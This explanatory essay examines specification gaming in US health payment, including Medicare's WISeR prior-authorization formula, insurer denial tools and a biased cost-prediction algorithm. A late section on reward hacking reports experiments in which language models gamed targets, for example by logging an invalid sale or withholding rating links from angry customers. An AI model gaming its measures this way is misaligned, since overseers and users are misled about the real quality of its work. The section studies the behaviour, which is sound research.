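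CMS chose six technology companies to review the requests, one for each state. *FOIA Request* (2026), a request for government records by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), lists them as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter.

If the woman with the broken hip lived in Ohio, had traditional Medicare and later needed a steroid injection for her back, her doctor could ask the company for approval first. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger her, according to its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). An approval lasts 120 days. Before refusing on medical grounds, the company must have a clinician confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a specialist.

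The doctor could also give the injection without asking for approval first. Medicare's regional contractor would then hold the bill while the company reviewed it, and the doctor would have 45 days to supply the records.

Doctors and patients can't appeal a refusal of the first kind directly. They can appeal only after the doctor gives the injection anyway, bills Medicare and is denied payment. Few doctors are likely to implant an expensive nerve stimulator on those terms.

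### How the companies earn money

Medicare's regional contractors also review some claims before payment, and CMS covers the cost of those reviews. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, contrasts this with WISeR, where the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. The law firm guide *CMS Payment Model Navigator* calls WISeR's payment method a departure from laws that generally restrict basing a reviewer's pay on coverage decisions.

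For each refusal that stands, the participant guide sets the payment as follows:

payment = 0.25 × *Q* × (1 − *D*) × *B*

*B* is the benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that area when a patient received the service, not counting the patient's share. *D* is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in the state denied as unnecessary in 2025, so that the company isn't paid for savings Medicare was making anyway. *Q* is a quality multiplier of 1, 0.95 or 0.90 that depends on measures such as accuracy and speed. CMS amended the payment terms in December 2025, and the current guide sets the rate at 25 percent, but EFF said in a March 2026 press release that the companies' share was up to 20 percent.

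With an invented benchmark of $1,000, a 5 percent denial rate in 2025 and the top quality score, a refusal is worth $237.50.

| What happens to the request | Patient qualified | Patient did not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Company approves it | $0 | $0 |
| Company refuses, and the doctor gives up | $237.50 | $237.50 |
| Company refuses, then approves a resubmission or loses an appeal | $0 | $0 |

The payment is the same in both columns. It depends on whether the refusal stands, which is a proxy for whether the care was unnecessary. That proxy is wrong whenever a doctor stops seeking approval for a patient who qualified for the care.

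The company has to pay its clinicians to review a contested refusal. If refusing a request costs $50 more in staff time than approving it, the company loses money on a refusal only when the chance of reversal is above 79 percent. Refusing a $20,000 nerve stimulator would be worth $4,750 to the company, so the chance of reversal would have to be almost 99 percent before the company lost money.

The quality multiplier changes this only slightly. A company that fell from the best score to the worst would lose 10 percent of its payments, but could make up the loss by having 11 percent more refusals stand. CMS can impose stronger penalties by demanding a corrective plan, withholding payment or removing the company from the trial.

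CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that a company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits. But the participant guide counts a request as new if it arrives more than 120 days after the first decision, so a company could apparently earn a second payment by refusing the patient the same service again after that. It could also keep its first payment if it approved the service then, or if a different doctor obtained approval sooner, even though Medicare would pay for the treatment in both cases.

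The formula also counts the whole benchmark as savings. If the woman takes painkillers and sees a physical therapist instead of having the injection, Medicare pays for those, but CMS does not subtract their cost from the benchmark. The formula does not account for her pain while she waits, except that slow answers can reduce the quality score.

A company that wrongly approves a request forgoes a payment it could have earned by refusing. But it earns nothing when doctors stop requesting unnecessary care. Medicare would gain most if every doctor learned the criteria and requested only care that met them, and the companies would then have no refusals to be paid for.

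An exemption program illustrates the conflict. A doctor or clinic that submits at least ten requests and has 90 percent of them approved can skip the reviews for a year or more. The company earns nothing from an exempt clinic's requests, and it can prevent an exemption by refusing two requests out of ten. CMS anticipated part of this problem and barred the companies from raising the 90 percent threshold, though they may lower it.

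### CMS's case for the trial

Traditional Medicare pays for a good deal of care that does patients little or no good. Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers* puts Medicare's 2022 spending on such care at up to $5.8 billion. Paying a fee for each injection encourages overtreatment, and a contractor that only recovers its costs has no financial incentive to find more of it.

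In its launch notice, *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS says that some private plans with newer technology approve requests almost instantly when the criteria are very clear. It says that WISeR leaves those criteria unchanged, and that the companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time because they bear the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and takes back a company's payment if the doctor or patient later wins an appeal.

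These safeguards work best for patients whose doctors persist. CMS could protect the others by paying the company a flat fee for each review and adjusting it by how often independent clinicians, rereading a random sample, agreed with the company's decisions. The company would then lose money for both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, whether or not anyone complained. CMS's audits already produce some of the information needed, but under the current formula accuracy is only one of the measures used to set an adjustment of at most 10 percent.

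### The first results

Use of the targeted services fell almost immediately. Neprash and Barnett compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country for the first half of 2026. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in those states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would have predicted, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other services. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

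In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) adds that use of services outside the program did not change significantly, so a general slowdown in those states is unlikely to explain the fall. He also notes that the records include patients who are not on Medicare. If only half the people receiving injections were subject to the reviews and nobody else's care changed, a 15 percent fall overall would mean a 30 percent fall among those subject to review.

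Neprash said the study can't yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Some of that care may only have been delayed. The companies' refusals are only one possible cause. Doctors may also have stopped requesting doubtful injections, or given up on justified ones because of the paperwork.

Data from Ohio could help separate these causes. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready, according to records EFF obtained. If it did so, and injections in Ohio fell as much as in the other states during that period, the trouble of requesting approval must have caused the drop, because Innovaccer was not denying any requests.

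Elsewhere, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The refusals were not necessarily wrong, because CMS had picked services prone to overuse and many doctors were using the forms for the first time. There was also enough money for proper review. At ten minutes each, reviewing 20,000 refusals would take about 3,300 hours, or between six and seven clinicians working full time for three months.

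The delays are better documented. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes CMS's letters to the companies. CMS told Genzeon in February that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and told Zyter that the company had sent no decision letters. In March, CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start-up schedule and said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

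The payment formula explains a high rate of refusals better than it explains the other problems. Unsent decision letters look more like the result of a rushed launch, since the formula gives no reason to withhold them. Either problem could harm patients. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Ohio doctors told CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old whose requests for back-pain treatment had been refused three times since January.

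The effect on Medicare's budget will probably be small at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, and that their cost grew mainly because prices rose. Prior authorization doesn't lower prices. CMS has also changed the payment rates for skin substitutes nationwide at the same time, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, savings from the new rates would look like savings from WISeR.

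### The records suit and the vote in Congress

EFF asked CMS in January 2026 for the companies' contracts and any tests of their software for accuracy, bias or invented information. CMS acknowledged the request in February but had released nothing when EFF (2026) sued on March 25. In response to the suit, CMS has since released the contracts, weekly status reports, its warning letters and 66 companies' applications to take part. As of early December, the released records listed on EFF's case page included no accuracy test of the six companies' software. CMS is still releasing documents.

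One of the released papers, a June 2025 planning document, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions in later years. A wrongful refusal or a delay of several weeks would be far more dangerous for patients who need these services than for most people waiting for a steroid injection.

In May 2026 GAO decided that CMS should have submitted the launch notice to Congress before the trial took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. Democrats then introduced a resolution to repeal WISeR, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking it up. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would ban funding for the trial, but the bill later stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

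## Which of these cases are specification gaming

Medicare published the formula it uses to pay the WISeR companies, so anyone can work out what it rewards. Outsiders have had to infer the objectives of most of the insurers' own systems from internal documents, court filings and former employees. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Stated purpose | What someone measured or rewarded | What did the optimising | Who gained | Error that counted little or not at all | Strength of evidence |
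|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital payment groups | Pay the average cost of each kind of patient | Recorded diagnoses | Coders, managers and for-profit chains | Hospitals | Complications the patient did not have | Strong that prices changed coding, weaker on how many codes were false |
| Medicare Advantage chart reviews | Match payment to members' health | Risk score | Insurers and vendors choosing what to look for | Insurers, and members through extra benefits | Unsupported codes already on file | Strong on extra payments, but misconduct mostly alleged or settled |
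| nH Predict and the staff target | Plan recovery and discharge | Days of care compared with the forecast | Managers and coordinators | UnitedHealth | Stays that ended too soon | Documents show the target, but not how many stays it cut short |
| CVS approval model | Approve requests without staff review | Staff savings minus the cost of "mistake" approvals | Analysts comparing settings | CVS | Wrongful denials | Internal documents from a test |
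| EviCore's "dial" | Speed up appropriate approvals | Savings for client insurers | Whoever set the cutoff | EviCore and its clients | Justified requests that doctors gave up on | Mostly anonymous former employees |
| Cigna's PxDx | Speed up payment of routine claims | Savings from denied claims | Staff who chose the tests on the list | Cigna | Wrongful denials without an appeal | Internal records, which Cigna says reporters misread |
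| AI scribes and coding software | Save doctors' time and complete their notes | Sometimes revenue | Vendors and clinics | Clinics and vendors | Illnesses the doctor did not address | Small coding effect in the best study |
| WISeR | Prevent wasteful care | Refusals that stand | Technology companies | The companies and Medicare | Justified care that doctors stop requesting | Public formula, but effect on patients unknown |

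In every row, the uncounted error fell mainly on someone other than the party that gained. There are three possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same system. The first is misspecification, where the system's owner chose a proxy for a worthwhile goal and the proxy stopped tracking that goal once somebody optimised it. The second is that the tool may have done what its owner wanted, at the patient's or taxpayer's expense. The third is that the new codes and denials may be corrections, more accurate than the old ones.

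### A model that predicted cost instead of need

The clearest case of a health algorithm in use with the wrong target is outside billing and coverage. Hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial software to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if the algorithm scored them above the 97th percentile.

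The program was for people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care. It predicted cost well. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

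The two results are compatible because Black patients received $1,801 less care a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport and work, as well as distrust and discrimination, may contribute. The algorithm did not use race, but training led it to give lower scores to people who receive less care because that made its cost predictions more accurate. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

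They then trained three new models that differed only in the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
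| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Even a hospital that cared only about money could have done better with another label. These programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on avoidable costs found more emergencies than the model trained on total costs. The model trained on illnesses found almost as many as the avoidable-cost model, and the group it selected had nearly twice the share of Black patients as the total-cost model's group.

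Doctors, who made many of the final enrollment decisions, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Together they tested a label that combined cost and health on existing data. It cut the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients who had the same scores, by 84 percent. The test does not show how much patients' care improved.

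### Which owners changed the target

The manufacturer's response suggests a rough test for the other cases. An owner who chose a bad proxy by mistake should want to replace it once they discover the error.

Medicare has often revised its payment formulas. It stopped paying hospitals more for age alone in 1988, and it later dropped angina from its risk model. The earlier formulas are good examples of misspecification that hospitals and plans exploited. But in April 2026 Medicare put off a broader update of the risk model, which suggests that accurate payment is not the government's only aim. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026), that delay is the main reason the final payment rates for 2027 are higher than those first proposed. Payments will rise by roughly $26 billion in total, about half of it from rising risk scores.

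The insurers' tools do worse on this test. naviHealth tightened its length-of-stay target after employees complained about early denials. Cigna expected its nerve-test denials to upset patients and went ahead. CVS kept prior authorization requirements because dropping them would have sacrificed too much in savings. None of this proves that the companies wanted wrongful denials, since a company may keep a target because it believes the errors are rare.

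### Tools that did what their owners wanted

CVS's approval model is the best example of a model doing what the company wanted. The company's analysts wrote down financial savings as the objective, and the model's settings differed in how much they saved. Nothing in the test suggests that the company was using savings as a proxy for better care.

Denials can serve the same aim without predictive software. In fall 2019, Humana changed the templates its reviewers used to explain decisions. According to documents obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a lead medical director called some of the additions "important for denial purposes" and wanted them to help the company "uphold a denial on appeal". Clearer explanations can help patients understand correct denials, but good wording can also make incorrect denials harder to overturn.

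Another instruction described in the same investigation is harder to interpret. In April 2022 naviHealth told employees who took calls from doctors' offices and hospitals not to guide the callers or give them answers to the company's questions. This could stop a hospital from gaming the questionnaire, though it could also leave an honest but incomplete answer uncorrected, which might lead to a denial for the patient.

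A Medicare Advantage plan receives public money on the condition that it covers what traditional Medicare covers. A tool can do what the insurer intends and still help the insurer break that condition, so an insurer cannot settle whether a case is specification gaming by saying its purpose is to save money.

### Whether the new decisions were more accurate

A more accurate process should correct errors in both directions. The rise in hospitals' coding in the mid-1980s partly passes this test, because auditors who recoded the charts attributed about two-thirds of the rise to a real change in patients. Chart reviews in Medicare Advantage mostly fail it, because nearly all added codes and hardly any deleted them, though many of the added codes were correct. In its minutes, UnitedHealthcare attributed its extra denials to evidence that reviewers had missed, but it mentioned only evidence against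 patients.

Appeals offer mixed support. Most appealed denials for long-term hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation stood, but AHA reports that reversal rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 percent across insurers. That range is hard to explain if every insurer applied Medicare's criteria equally well, though some insurers' patients may have appealed weaker cases than others.

Humana's figures also count against correction as the explanation for rising denials. In *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal's office reports that Humana denied 6.3 percent of nursing-facility requests in 2022 and 13.5 percent in June 2024. Nearly all of the additional denials that patients appealed were overturned, and more should have survived if they had been more accurate. The letter gives no overturn rate for 2022, so it doesn't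 show whether accuracy got worse.

For AI scribes, most of the studies measured billing but not accuracy. Their results could reflect either correction or inflated coding.

### Whose purpose counts

The same event can be a success for one party and a failure for another.

| Event | Vendor | Insurer | Medicare | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chart review adds a real illness and leaves a false one on file | Success, if it earns a share of the revenue | Success | Overpays for the false code | May gain extra benefits |
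| Coverage ends while the patient still qualifies | Success, if it earns a share of the savings | Success | Does not get the care it paid for | Loses care or pays for it |
| Coverage ends when the patient no longer qualifies | Success | Success | Success | Loses nothing the plan owed |
| A cost-based score passes over a sicker patient | Failure, once it learns of the problem | May miss an avoidable emergency | May miss an avoidable emergency | Misses extra help |

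In June 2026 HHS OIG wrote that insurers who wrongly deny care "are not delivering the full value that taxpayers pay them to provide". By that standard, a tool that causes a wrongful denial has failed even if it met every target its owner set.

Hospital coding and one-sided chart reviews are specification gaming, judged by Medicare's purpose, to the extent that they brought in money for codes the records did not support. People did this gaming with the help of software. naviHealth's target is also gaming if it led staff to end stays that patients still needed, which the documents make plausible but do not measure. The CVS model and PxDx were not gaming when judged by the insurers' financial aims. WISeR's payment formula is misspecified, but the first results can't show whether the companies have exploited it.

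### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

In the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for error. Suppose a Medicare Advantage plan screens 1,000 members for unreported heart failure, which 100 of them have. The software flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, so 45 of the 135 flagged members don't have the disease. Nobody has cheated, but if the plan reports every flag without checking, a third of the new codes will be false.

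The extremal kind occurs when a relationship that held under ordinary conditions no longer holds at the extremes. Medicare estimates the cost of heart failure using data on patients in traditional Medicare, whose doctors often record only the illnesses they are treating. A plan that searches every chart will find milder cases, for which the same payment is too high.

In the causal kind, somebody changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate. A patient who recovers quickly tends to leave a nursing facility early, so a short stay is some evidence of recovery. If naviHealth ends her coverage, her stay gets shorter, but she doesn't recover any faster.

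The adversarial kind of Goodhart's law involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed British bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed the snakes. In 1988 Medicare in effect began paying hospitals more for recording complications, and hospitals recorded more of them. This differs from the cobra effect because many of the complications already existed and had just not been recorded.

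The harm depends partly on how large the errors can get. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors weaken a proxy only slightly. But if enormous errors are common enough, the goal can get worse as the proxy rises through its highest values. Auditing a random sample of charts could show which pattern risk scores follow.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a breakdown in the relationship between a proxy and the goal the optimiser intends. If CVS intended only to save money, savings were its goal rather than a proxy, so none of the four kinds of Goodhart effect applies from the company's point of view.

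### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Economists had studied this problem in human workplaces long before language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would concentrate on what the tests covered and neglect curiosity and writing. In a simple version of the paper's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and earns

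wage = *α* × measured result + *β*

where *α* is the strength of the incentive and *β* is fixed pay. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a higher *α* draws effort away from whatever the employer can't measure. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the lower *α* should be. The best contract can even set it at zero, which means a flat wage.

naviHealth's coordinators had to find patients who no longer needed a nursing facility and protect those who still did. Suppose an hour spent finding unnecessary days saves $300, while an hour spent making the case for a patient who needs more time prevents $500 of harm. If the coordinator's score counts only days, every hour should go to finding unnecessary days, even though the other task is worth more.

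Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also supports splitting such jobs between workers, with strong incentives for the one whose results are easy to measure and weaker incentives for the other. naviHealth could have had one group arrange discharges and another group, with no length-of-stay target, decide which cases to refer to a medical director.

But the theory assumes that the employer benefits from both tasks. An employer that cared only about savings could sensibly choose naviHealth's target. So the theory explains how the target could distort coordinators' work, but can't show whether managers made a mistake in setting it.

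### How far the comparison with reward hacking goes

Specification gaming by trained models is often called reward hacking. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to it. They assume that good work has many qualities and that the developers' evaluation covers only some of them. A quality with true importance *w* that the evaluation leaves out then influences the model only by

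(1 − *λ*) × *w*

where *λ* is how far the evaluation, rather than the developers' real aim, drives the model's behavior. If *λ* is 0.8, an unmeasured quality gets a fifth of the weight it deserves. Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, some distortion is unavoidable whatever the training method. The proof does not show that the distortion is always large. CVS's test gave wrongful denials no weight, as if *λ* were 1.

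Models exploit such gaps in experiments. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight tests. In one, a model short of its sales quota could reach it by logging an invalid sale. Every frontier model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the tests. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. Most of the models dated from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

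In another of the tests, a customer service model had to send each customer a link for rating its work, and it could improve its score by not sending the link to angry customers. UnitedHealthcare had the idea of predicting which denials patients would appeal. If the company had reversed only those denials, it could have improved its appeal record in much the same way.

Gaming a target doesn't require special training or bad intentions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier models, without any training for the task, scored well on the reward they could see but did worse on hidden safety goals. A clinic might therefore get inflated codes by telling a language model to meet a revenue target, though the experiments did not involve medical records. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that unmeasured qualities can be neglected without a malicious agent. This could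 happen at an insurer whose employees all meet reasonable-looking targets but never hear from the patients who gave up.

The comparison is weaker because insurers' managers usually chose the savings target themselves and could see its financial results. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming only if the developers or users did not intend it. An AI developer who finds a loophole generally wants to close it, but an insurer may lose money by doing so.

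The target is also easier to examine for a trained model than for a company's staff. Wang and Huang propose inspecting a reward model before release to predict which qualities the trained model will neglect, whereas patients needed a court order to obtain naviHealth's staff performance measures.

### Remedies that change the objective

The most direct remedy is to fine insurers for wrongful denials. An insurer that loses an appeal mostly pays for care it already owed. Suppose a wrongful nursing-facility denial saves the insurer $16,000, the average payment for a stay in traditional Medicare, and has a 17 percent chance of being reversed, as appeal figures for June 2024 imply. The insurer would expect to lose money on such a denial only if the fine for each reversal were more than about $78,000. A smaller fine might be enough, because people with good cases probably appeal more often than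 these figures suggest.

Insurers already face a mild penalty of this kind because lost appeals lower a plan's star rating, but that penalty gives them little reason to avoid wrongful denials that nobody appeals.

Random audits would fill this gap. If auditors also checked one in ten of the denials that had not been reversed, and caught every mistake among them, the necessary fine in the example would fall to about $47,000. HHS OIG showed in its 2022 study that such reviews are feasible, but its 247 cases were spread across 15 insurers. To estimate one insurer's error rate to within about two percentage points, auditors would need roughly 1,100 randomly chosen denials.

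The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended a narrower approach, in which Medicare would audit insurers whose denial rates rise noticeably. That rule would have flagged UnitedHealthcare after 2019 but probably not CVS, whose nursing-facility denials grew mainly because it reviewed more requests. A random audit doesn't depend on a change in the denial rate.

Medicare could require chart reviews used for risk scores to delete unsupported codes as well as add missing ones. Starting in 2027, CMS will apply a simpler rule that excludes unlinked chart reviews. Norwood's *CMS 2027 Medicare Advantage final rate announcement* quotes the agency's reason, that payment should reflect health "as evidenced by clinical encounters". The exclusion removes the reward for searching charts for diagnoses that aren't linked to a visit, but it also discards some correct diagnoses and leaves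 false codes from visits in place. Requiring reviews to delete codes as well as add them would keep the correct diagnoses, but auditors would have to reread some charts to check that plans had looked for deletions as hard as for additions.

Paying reviewers a flat amount removes their personal reason to refuse care, but it also gives them less reason to look for waste, which is the drawback of low incentives in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Flat pay would suit the WISeR companies, because Medicare could pay them for each review and keep any savings itself. It would do less inside a private insurer, because even if every reviewer earned a fixed salary, the company would still keep the money from denials and decide which cases reviewers saw.

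Of all these changes, the new label for the cost-predicting algorithm has the most direct evidence. The manufacturer was also willing to adopt it, since it could predict illness without giving up the savings its customers wanted. Insurers would lose revenue if they paid for their wrongful denials or deleted their false codes, so Medicare or Congress would probably have to require these changes.
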